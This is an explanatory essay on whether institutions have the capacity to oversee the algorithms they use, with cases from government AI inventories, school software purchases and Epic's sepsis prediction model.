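# When Institutions Cannot Keep Up with the Algorithms They Oversee

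## What overseeing an algorithm requires

In 1990 the Netherlands moved speeding fines from criminal to administrative law and built a computer system that issues fines from roadside camera photographs of number plates, with no official judging the case. This is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or shapes a decision about a person, whether by fixed rules or by a model learned from data. Benefit agencies, courts, schools, hospitals and police forces all use such systems. Some only shape the decision. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public list of government AI, describes a tool that the country's employment department uses to highlight "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The tool influences what the officers read before they make the decision themselves.

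Overseeing an algorithm means finding out what it does, judging whether that is acceptable, and correcting or stopping the algorithm if it is not. Many scholars of law and public administration worry that institutions adopt software faster than they gain the means to oversee it.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of algorithm follows rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a driver who goes 15 kilometres an hour over the limit gets a set fine. The Dutch traffic fines work this way, and *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) explains why such areas of law suit computers. A statute with an if/then structure is easy to turn into a decision tree, unlike one that only lists the interests an official must weigh. Anyone who has the rules and the facts can work out the result by hand. But the rules can leave out circumstances that matter. A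 prosecutor could once lower a fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the new system.

A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person, case or place is to have some outcome, such as fraud, rearrest or illness. A program, rather than a person, works out the rule by finding which features went together with the outcome in past cases, then applies it to new ones. The agency picks a cut-off and acts on everyone above it. Some of those people will be false flags, cases wrongly marked as a problem, and there can be many of them even when the score is fairly good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a score catches 80 of those while wrongly marking 5 percent of the 9,900 honest ones. It flags 575 claims, of which 495, or 86 percent, are honest.

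Generative AI produces text or images instead of a number. Its best-known form is the large language model, which can summarise a file, draft a letter or answer a question. AI agents built on such models carry out a series of steps, such as searching a database and then updating a record. The same request can produce different answers, and Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that this can take a system beyond anything its inspectors planned for. A model can also produce fluent text without having done the job it seems to have done. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models on their own do not reproduce how child welfare caseworkers reach decisions, which involves going back over the case, discussing it with others and following set procedures.

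The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, an essay on environmental and health regulation, argues, however, that in some parts of government machine learning differs only in degree from the complicated models agencies have used for decades. Most of the public and many policymakers could not understand those models either.

### The chain of oversight

Oversight consists of six jobs, and different people normally do each.

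1. Know that the system exists. An agency's managers and IT office should be able to say what they run. Some governments also keep an algorithm register, a list, usually public, of the automated systems they use.
2. Test it before use. The vendor or the in-house developers go first. The institution that will rely on a bought or borrowed model should then try it on its own population, and keep doing so once the model is running, a practice that specialists call local validation.
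3. Review cases. Caseworkers, nurses, teachers and police officers check single decisions, before or after these take effect.
4. Measure results in use. Agency analysts, internal auditors, a national audit office or outside researchers do a system audit, which checks performance across many decisions, usually on a sample.
5. Hear appeals. A complaints unit inside the agency comes first, then tribunals, courts and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies.
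6. Enforce the law from outside. Regulators such as data protection authorities and equality bodies can hold powers over many institutions, and sometimes over their vendors too.

None of these can replace another. In the fraud example, a caseworker who reviews one flagged file may well clear an honest claimant, but finding out that 86 percent of the flags are wrong requires counting errors across many files. An appeal body sees an even smaller share of cases, because only people who object reach it. After the Dutch student finance law of 1986, a computer decided each grant application and printed the letter, and a person assessed the case only if the student lodged a formal objection.

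Under the standards collected in the Knight Institute essay, an agency should state a tool's purpose before anyone builds it and specify the range of cases it suits, since a model trained on part of a population may not work for the rest. The standards also call for evaluation throughout the tool's life, since a test before use provides little evidence of how the tool will perform years later.

When people speak of keeping a human in the loop, they usually mean case review. It helps only if the reviewer can override the system, replacing its result with another, and is willing to do so. The main psychological obstacle is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Bovens and Zouridis report early evidence of this from research by Groothuis and Svensson in 2000 on expert systems, programs that apply written rules to a case.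 Decisions were legally much better where the program supported them fully. Most of the errors came where it covered only part of the problem, because civil servants relied on it there too. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that half-automated offices may be the worst arrangement.

### What capacity consists of

Institutional capacity is the staff, expertise, time, information, legal authority and independence an institution has for a given task. Capacity varies by task, so a hospital with excellent doctors may have nobody who can test a prediction model.

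| Part of capacity | What it means for oversight | How its lack shows |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough people to do the checking | Cases pile up, or one person approves them in bulk |
| Expertise | The skill to read a test result and question it | The agency takes the vendor's accuracy figure on trust |
| Time | Hours for each case, and weeks before a launch | Reviewers click "accept" and testing stops at the deadline |
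| Information | Access to data, code, reasons and outcomes | The reviewer sees a score and nothing that explains it |
| Authority | Legal power to demand answers, override or stop | An inspector finds the fault and can only recommend a change |
| Independence | Freedom from the vendor and from the project's sponsors | The people who judge the system need it to succeed |

An institution can have plenty of one of these and none of another. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies about how their organisations check digital projects. Units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility had real authority, and some could veto a project. But they became involved in response to triggers such as a new project or a new type of data, and the agencies generally did not treat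 oversight as continuing after approval. Outside the digital units, staff had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw extra checking duties as a burden. Six people, all recruited through a course on AI in the public sector, cannot represent German government, let alone other governments. Still, they describe a clear case of strong authority at the second job in the chain and very little of anything at the fourth.

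Regulators can be in the same position. Engin and colleagues observe that a regulator may require a company to make its system transparent and still be unable to tell whether the company has done so. Overseers can also have the expertise but lack the information. In *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) note that the trade secrets exception in the US Freedom of Information Act covers technical details of tools that agencies buy from private vendors, so an outside researcher with the skills to audit a tool may not be able to get the details needed to do it. Cohen and colleagues also describe how an agency loses independence when it relies on a company to supply and update its tools, because the company gains some control over what the agency sees.

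Time is harder to observe, because an official's formal powers look the same on a quiet day as on a busy one. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) model front-line discretion as a limited supply that a worker must spread over a period, and compare the model with records from a homelessness service. Overrides of the standard recommendation peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The data are descriptive and do not show that later clients lost out, but they suggest that a written power to override is a poor guide to how often workers will use it.

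### Where the idea of a lag comes from

The claim that institutions trail behind technology is older than machine learning. Its best-known form is the dilemma of control, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in 1980. While a technology is young it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, businesses, habits and jobs have grown up around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge's book, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

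*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that technology has been controlled much better than the dilemma, taken literally, would allow. Fatal accidents have fallen for decades in civil aviation, which has standardised designs and technically competent operators who track even minor failures. New machines also often do harm in ways that are already well understood, such as by emitting a known pollutant. The article finds risks much harder to manage where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, or where the danger depends on how people respond to it. By that test, fines set by a fixed rule should be fairly easy to oversee, while a language model that many offices use for many purposes should be hard.

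Collingridge also proposed remedies for the dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that most people who cite it ignore them. His remedies include keeping other options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that are too expensive to change. For a public agency, the other option is largely its own staff. Once its caseworkers have gone, the agency has to hire and train caseworkers again to return to human judgement.

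Lawyers have their own version, the pacing problem, which is the subject of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In his chapter, Gary Marchant, an American law professor, divides the problem into two parts. The first is that some laws assume the world won't change. In 1990 the US Congress tied graduated penalties for smog to the existing ozone limit, although the same statute told the environmental regulator to review that limit every five years. When the regulator changed the limit in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and repair followed. The second is that institutions are slowing down. Legislatures often act only after a crisis, and agencies must produce ever more analysis to defend a new rule in court. Marchant later recommended "soft law", such as codes of conduct and private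 standards, as the practical answer for AI. But in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he also reports that about two-thirds of 634 such AI programmes had no public mechanism to make sure they delivered what they promised.

Not everyone accepts that law should try to keep up. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general law on fraud, injury, contract and due process already covers new technology, and that hurried statutes freeze early designs and favour the big companies that help write them. This argument has some merit, and the ozone ladder could serve as an example for Dickinson as easily as for Marchant. But as Andrew Askland notes in the introduction to the Marchant volume, no one can apply a legal principle to facts they do not understand. This is true of old principles as well as new ones, so someone still has to find out what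 the software did.

Some of the most important changes also happened gradually. Dutch student grants went from paper to near-complete automation over about thirty years, and Bovens and Zouridis remark that there was never an explicit debate about whether this was desirable. Their account builds on the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, whose *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) studied schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose workers deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. Lipsky argued that these workers' routines in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature wrote. He also saw a "built-in contradiction" in the work: the job calls for a response to each individual, but the caseload forces workers to process people in bulk.

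The grants office shows both sides of that discretion. Officials there knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. But they might also give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused a student after seeing him arrive by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject computer-generated proposals, and after 1986 they typed in forms.

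This process moved discretion to the people who designed the system. They had to decide what a vague word in the statute meant, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect, and each choice then applied to every student at once. When designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into code, an administrative court rejected their reading of the law. A wrong line of code affects everyone it covers, not just the people who deal with one biased official. The older safeguards, such as supervisors' signatures and individual appeals, developed around decisions made by individual officials. Bovens and Zouridis proposed new safeguards for automated decisions, including parliamentary review of how agencies translate law into software, public access to the decision trees, and hardship clauses for cases the rules do not fit.

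Zouridis and Bovens limited the argument to large offices that handle thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. With Marlies van Eck, they later extended it to organisations that use data science to decide where to direct resources and when to intervene (2020).

### Three explanations of harm

When an automated system hurts people, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did by raising false welfare debts, there are three competing explanations. The first is a weak institution, where the body in charge lacked the capacity to notice or correct the errors. The second is faulty design, where the rule or model was wrong for its task and would have done damage even under capable overseers. The third is policy choice, where the people in power wanted the result, or knew of the harm and accepted it, and the software carried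 out their decision.

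## Knowing what is in use and testing it before purchase: government inventories and schools

Nobody can test, correct or stop a system without knowing that it is running. With an inventory, managers know what to test, auditors know where to sample, and the people affected know what to ask about. Usually, a central office defines which systems count, each agency reports the ones it has, and the central office publishes the results, sometimes with parts left out.

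The second step is the weak one because an agency can report only what its staff know about and recognise as falling under the definition. The central office could check the answers against contracts, payment records and the software on official computers, but that takes staff and time. New York has tried inventories at two levels of government, and auditors have examined both.

### Audits of New York City and New York State

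In 2023, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of AI use at four New York City agencies (children's services, police, education and buildings) from January 2019 to November 2022. According to City & State (2023), none had a formal policy for tracking the purposes or outcomes of its AI tools, and only children's services kept detailed records. The buildings department said it used no AI, but it let approved facade inspectors use it, so an inventory of the department's own software would not have included those tools.

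DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive, and was still developing its process for assessing risks. It had made some progress, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a steering committee. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns. It also still relied on agencies to report their own tools. The city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. Without an independent count, there is no way to tell whether that reflects better reporting, more AI or both.

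The New York City Council had already unanimously passed a package of bills called the GUARD Act in November 2025. City & State (2025) counted it as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's use of algorithms. "Vendors ran ahead while government stood still," said Jennifer Gutiérrez, who sponsored two of the bills, in the council's announcement (New York City Council, 2025). The laws create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools before agencies deploy them, set rules for buying them, take complaints and publish a list of the tools it has assessed.

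The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in the summer that work was going ahead and that the budget included six posts, but by early September it had announced nothing more about the office's work or plans. Six posts are few for this job. If one assessment takes one person a month, six people could complete 72 a year, with no time left for complaints, purchasing rules or rechecking systems already in use.

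DiNapoli's audit of New York's state government, published in April 2025, covered the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. The state had an eight-page AI policy, with two sentences on managing bias, but no inventory of its AI. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls under a contract that did not address bias, even though bias could expose a prisoner to an unnecessary investigation. None of the four agencies had periodically audited its AI, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. The motor vehicles department disputed part of this, saying it had written procedures for testing the tool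 it uses to check documents. The Office for the Aging said at first that it had not known of the state policy.

The auditors also predicted that the state's planned inventory would miss some systems, and it did. When the state published its first list on 30 December 2025, 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported 19 tools between them. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) compared the list with contract records and public announcements. The motor vehicles department had reported two tools but not the facial recognition system it had used since 2010, which the auditors had written about eight months earlier. The state police were not on the list, though contract records showed that they used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The list also omitted chatbots at at least seven county social services departments.

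Zou's reporting suggests several reasons for the gaps. The policy covered AI that "directly impacts the public", which an agency could reasonably read as excluding a tool that ranks permit applications for staff or helps them sort child welfare cases. Agencies could also ask the state to withhold entries for privacy or safety, and nobody outside government knows how many did. Some tools belonged to contractors, or to local bodies spending state money. The criminal justice agency funds police technology across the state, including licence plate readers, but said it does not track grant recipients' use of AI. The state's technology director told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be", and the list carried a disclaimer that his office had not independently validated the entries.

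Agencies may also have a motive to stay off such a list, because a label such as "high-risk" usually brings extra duties. California's agencies reported no high-risk AI for 2025, despite public controversies over several programmes. In the Netherlands, Ewout Irrgang of the national audit office told a broadcaster that "there is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", so that organisations can avoid the stricter European rules (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

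New York State's second list is due on 30 December 2026. In June the state narrowed the reporting duty from "state entities" to "state agencies" and dropped a provision that had required some agencies to assess risks jointly with the technology office. Most agencies now assess risks largely on their own.

### Registers in other governments

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner counted 64 statutes that allow automated decisions, the earliest from 2001, and identified 23 agencies that could rely on them. Most of the systems that make these decisions apply fixed rules, such as a formula for a benefit payment. In October 2025 the office searched the agencies' websites as a member of the public might, and it published the results in January 2026. Four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions but were unclear about how. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming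 that they used it, and ten did not mention it in the information the law requires them to publish. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

The reviewers found outside evidence of undisclosed use, such as press articles and independent reviews, for only two of the 19 agencies. They could not tell whether the other 17 used automation, because having permission to automate does not prove that an agency does so, and the reviewers did not ask the agencies what they ran. That uncertainty is itself a poor result, since Australian law requires agencies to publish how they make decisions, and a person who does not know that software made a decision is unlikely to challenge the software.

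The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm to help select families and wrongly accused thousands of them of childcare benefit fraud. Registration is voluntary. The register had 675 entries at the start of 2025 (government letter to the Dutch House of Representatives, 2025), 1,074 that September (count by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, 2025) and 1,424 in spring 2026 (Dutch Algorithm Register).

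These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many algorithms the government has. In 2023 the responsible minister told parliament that there was no overview of how many high-risk algorithms central government used, and that filling the register was supposed to provide one. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) came closest to an outside count. It surveyed 70 central government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, only 5 percent of them in the register. That percentage somewhat overstates the problem, because 167 of the systems were experiments and about two-thirds served mainly internal purposes, such as turning speech into text. But the organisations were reporting on themselves, so the true total may have been higher.

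Many entries lack the document an overseer would most want to see, an impact assessment that sets out whom a system could harm and how the agency will prevent it. AI Equilibrium's *AI in Public Sector* reports that Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, examined the register in December 2025 and found that 53 percent of the high-impact algorithms had no such assessment and that municipalities gave the same type of system different risk ratings. The Dutch data protection authority said that almost all registered algorithms lacked a fundamental rights assessment. The two findings are compatible because the authority counted every entry, including minor ones, and looked for one particular kind of assessment.

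One entry describes a tool that compares a visitor's face with the photo on an identity document. The municipality or agency running it classed it as high-risk and in use but left the impact assessment field empty. The assessment may still have been done, but finding out requires asking for the document, which can be slow. When Bits of Freedom requested such documents from municipalities in 2025, even Utrecht, which has designed its own impact assessment with an ethical component, could not supply them within the legal deadline.

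*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed inventory entry helps the people who hold governments to account. Eight people took part: staff of a Dutch city, municipal ombudsmen and members of civil society organisations. The test used the city's entry for Avola, a program that applies written welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The entry listed the datasets, the legal articles, the caseworker's role and the complaints route, and recorded that the city had carried out two impact assessments.

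The participants then drew maps of how the program, the caseworkers and the people supervising them fitted together. From these the researchers identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denial of benefits, performance that worsens over time, and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. An ombudsman can learn from the register that Avola exists and whom to ask about it, but not whether it works. The study was narrow, with eight participants, one program and nobody from the software's developer, but the result is useful because Avola is about as easy to understand as these systems get.

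Registers may do more good inside government than outside it, and that benefit would be worth having even if few citizens read them. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research which found that having to fill in an entry has a "disciplinary effect" because it makes an organisation take stock of its systems and their risks.

US federal agencies once widely neglected to report their uses of AI, but now list them in fair detail. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked whether agencies had carried out the duties in one statute and two presidential orders on AI. They could publicly verify fewer than 40 percent of the requirements, and about half of the agencies required to file an inventory had not. They blamed a shortage of leadership and resources more than bad law. In the 2024 inventory, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, and Dedyaev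 (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, notes that the number at major agencies had more than doubled in a year. Federal agencies must also decide whether each use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety, and potentially harmful uses get a closer review. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told Zou that New York should adopt a similarly clear definition.

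### How a school buys a system

The best time to look for a system's faults is before signing a contract. A careful purchase has four steps. First, the buyer writes a specification of which decision the tool should improve, for whom, and how many errors are tolerable. Second, it asks the vendor for evidence and checks that the evidence comes from the version on sale and from people similar to those the tool will affect. Third, it runs a local validation, a trial that compares the tool's results with outcomes staff already know. Finally, it negotiates a contract that lets it see the data, inspect the method or appoint someone who can, and keep its records intact if it leaves.

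Schools buy a lot of software and have few people who can test it, so they show what happens when buyers skip these steps. *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (Diliberti, Lake and Weiner, 2025), a survey for the research institute RAND, found that 48 percent of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, up from 23 percent a year earlier. The figure was 67 percent in low-poverty districts and 39 percent in high-poverty ones. In RAND's *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), 45 percent of principals said that their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI. These figures overstate how prepared schools are to buy AI, since most such training is about using it in class, and teachers who can write a good prompt may not know how to check an error rate.

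Since the early 2010s, Wisconsin's education department has given schools a risk score for each pupil in the middle grades that estimates the chance of graduating on time. The score comes from a model trained on past pupils' test scores, attendance, discipline records, family income and race. Schools got the scores free, so there was no purchase that required anyone to ask what they were for. Head teachers could not check the scores either, because a school sees only its own pupils and learns years later whether they graduated.

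*False Alarm* (Feathers, 2023), an investigation for the news site The Markup, found that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. The department's analysts had found in 2021 that false alarms were much more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for white ones, but two years later the department had not told the schools.

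*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of records and found that the model sorted pupils accurately by risk. Most pupils graduate, so even a decent score produces many false flags, as in the benefit fraud example. More damagingly, the warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out no effect at all. They also argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts with low graduation rates, without scoring individual pupils. A specification that began with the aim of getting more pupils to graduate would have brought up that cheaper option before anyone built the model.

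AI-writing detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A teacher usually has no way to check whether a flagged essay was flagged correctly. In 2023 Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many schools and universities already used, added a detector and claimed that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of documents. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off within months. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, so even a 1 percent error rate would have meant about 750 papers falsely flagged. The university also complained that Turnitin gave no detailed account of how the detector worked.

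Average error rates can also hide large differences between groups. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors marked more than 60 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Turnitin's product was not among the seven, and detectors have improved since. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few errors on longer passages. Results for one product are therefore a poor guide to other products, or to later versions of the same one.

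A school could test a detector cheaply itself. It has essays from before 2022, when language models were not yet in common use, and it can collect more under supervision. If the detector flags none of 300 such essays, the school can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of false flags on that kind of writing is below 1 percent. It should repeat the test with essays by pupils who are learning English. The test would not show how many AI-written essays the detector misses, but it would indicate how often the detector wrongly flags pupils' own work, which matters most to honest pupils.

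The Houston school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model sold by the software company SAS. The model predicts pupils' progress from their earlier test results and attributes any difference between their actual and predicted progress to the teacher. Specialists call the result a value-added score. The district used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated its equations and code as trade secrets, and the district neither checked the scores itself nor hired anyone to do so.

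The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed a trial on the claim that the district had denied teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. Teachers could not verify their scores without the secret material, and the judge noted that bad data or faulty code could cause errors. Mistakes were also difficult to correct because each score depended on the others, so fixing one meant rerunning the whole analysis. The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. On this view, a public body may use a crude measure if it lets people check how their own results were produced.

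The judge let SAS keep its code secret. The remedy was for the district to stop making "high stakes employment decisions based on secret algorithms". That rightly puts the burden on the buyer, since the district had chosen to sign a contract that left it unable to explain its own dismissals. In a settlement that October, Houston agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

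In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched "Ed", a generative AI chatbot that was supposed to guide each pupil through school work, grades and services. The vendor was AllHere, a small company that had previously made text-messaging software to reduce absences. The contract was worth up to $6 million, and the district had paid about half of that when AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave in June. The district then switched the chatbot off, three months after the launch.

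It had been hard for the district to check where pupils' data went and whether AllHere was financially sound. A former senior engineer at the company told Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower: L.A. Schools' Chatbot Misused Student Data as Tech Co. Crumbled*, that the chatbot broke the district's rules by sending pupils' information to outside companies that did not need it. AllHere filed for bankruptcy, and in November 2024 federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, alleging that she had claimed revenue of $3.7 million for a year in which the company earned about $11,000. If professional investors could be misled about the company's finances, a school district's purchasing staff would probably have struggled to assess them too. A smaller trial and payment by results would have limited the loss even if nobody had detected the problem.

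Large technology offices make similar mistakes. New York City's technology office collects the city's inventory of algorithms. It also ran MyCity, an online portal for city services, and had spent $100 million on it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the office had managed the project and the contracts poorly.

### Banning student use

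In September 2026 the two largest US school districts took a simpler course. New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, according to "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" (Education Week, September 2026). Some advocates in New York had asked for a moratorium until the city had suitable guidance, which it still lacked days before classes began.

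The case for a ban is strongest where a district cannot do the checking described above. A district without staff to test a chatbot for wrong answers, privacy leaks or effects on learning can at least decline to use it on children, who have little say. A pause also gives the district time to write a specification and run trials. Some supporters have a more basic objection. Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, welcomed the new policies as a "first step, not a final word" and argued that schools with declining reading and maths scores should return to teaching the basics.

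A school ban, however, does not stop pupils from using the same chatbots on their phones at home, where no teacher can correct them. Those with knowledgeable parents will learn to use AI anyway, and others may not. A ban is also awkward to enforce. A teacher who suspects that a pupil used AI for homework must again rely on a detector, which can wrongly flag the pupil's own work. The pupil is then accused of breaking a rule as well as cheating.

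A temporary ban in the lower grades seems reasonable if the district uses the time to build up its ability to test, and much less reasonable if the ban is a substitute for testing. Either way, the district still needs to compile an inventory, because it cannot turn off features it does not know it has. Software companies keep adding generative AI to search engines, word processors and learning platforms that schools already use, often through an update rather than a new contract.

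## Hospitals that use prediction models they have not tested

Many of the prediction models hospitals use come with the electronic health record, the database where staff enter test results, prescriptions and notes. The model reads the record, recalculates a risk score every 15 minutes or so, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a cut-off. Switching on such a model is much easier than finding out whether it works, although hospitals look better placed than schools to check their software. They employ people who read clinical studies, and they often know within days whether a patient became as ill as a model predicted.

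### Why a model can fail in a new hospital

Developers train a clinical model on data from patients at particular hospitals, and patients elsewhere may be older, poorer or sicker. In *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a study of one model at nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient visits and stays. The model predicts sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It performed worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because early sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very ill.

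Hospitals also collect data differently. A later version of the same model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a standard blood count. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta began in that first hour with no blood count available, compared with 30 percent at the University of Michigan.

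A model's predictions also depend on the habits of staff. If doctors at the original hospitals ordered a certain test only when they suspected an infection, the order itself becomes a predictor. The order does not help predict infection in a hospital that gives everyone the test. A model that is accurate when a hospital adopts it can also become less accurate as treatments, record-keeping and patients change. The alerts themselves can alter the data, since a doctor who receives one may order tests and antibiotics that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

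### Epic's sepsis model

About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. An automatic warning appeals to hospitals because early treatment saves lives but the first signs are ambiguous, and because regulators judge hospitals partly on their sepsis results.

Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, built its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic did not charge for it, so, as with Wisconsin's dropout scores, there was no purchase to prompt questions about the evidence. In 2021 Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarised an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms.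 Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model.

Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, the system had licensed Epic's sepsis prediction model, but nobody had independently checked how well it performed. Singh and colleagues then compared the model's scores with who developed sepsis in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, within the range Epic recommended. The table is calculated from their totals.

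| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a model catches, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 of 6,971, or 12 percent. Alert burden is the amount of checking the alerts create. The model flagged 18 percent of all stays, and staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they had reassessed patients at every high score to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case.

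Researchers often summarize a model's performance with the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. A coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan result was 0.63.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that each hospital should tune the cut-off to the staff who get the alerts (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Raising the cut-off would not fix the model. It missed two-thirds of the cases at the low cut-off and would have missed more at a higher one, and the area under the curve does not depend on the cut-off. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not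 received antibiotics in time. That is a better argument, since those are the patients an alert could help, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. A hospital might reasonably accept that workload, but only if it knew the number.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained, without accusing Epic of miscalculating, that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to detect sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

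Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 stays at Michigan to measure how much a sepsis model's accuracy depended on when its scores were recorded. With every score up to discharge included, the area under the curve was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47 when they also removed scores from after the first sign that clinicians were testing for or treating it. Some of the drop may be due to records having less data early in a stay, but the model did no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis, which is when a warning is most useful.

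Results elsewhere varied, but few were good. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 at the nine hospitals in Malcom's account. They pooled outside tests of several Epic models and got 0.65 for the original sepsis model. Some of Epic's other products held up better. Its deterioration index, which predicts intensive care transfers and deaths, scored 0.79, compared with the company's own figure of 0.80. So a hospital cannot assume that a vendor's figures are either right or inflated.

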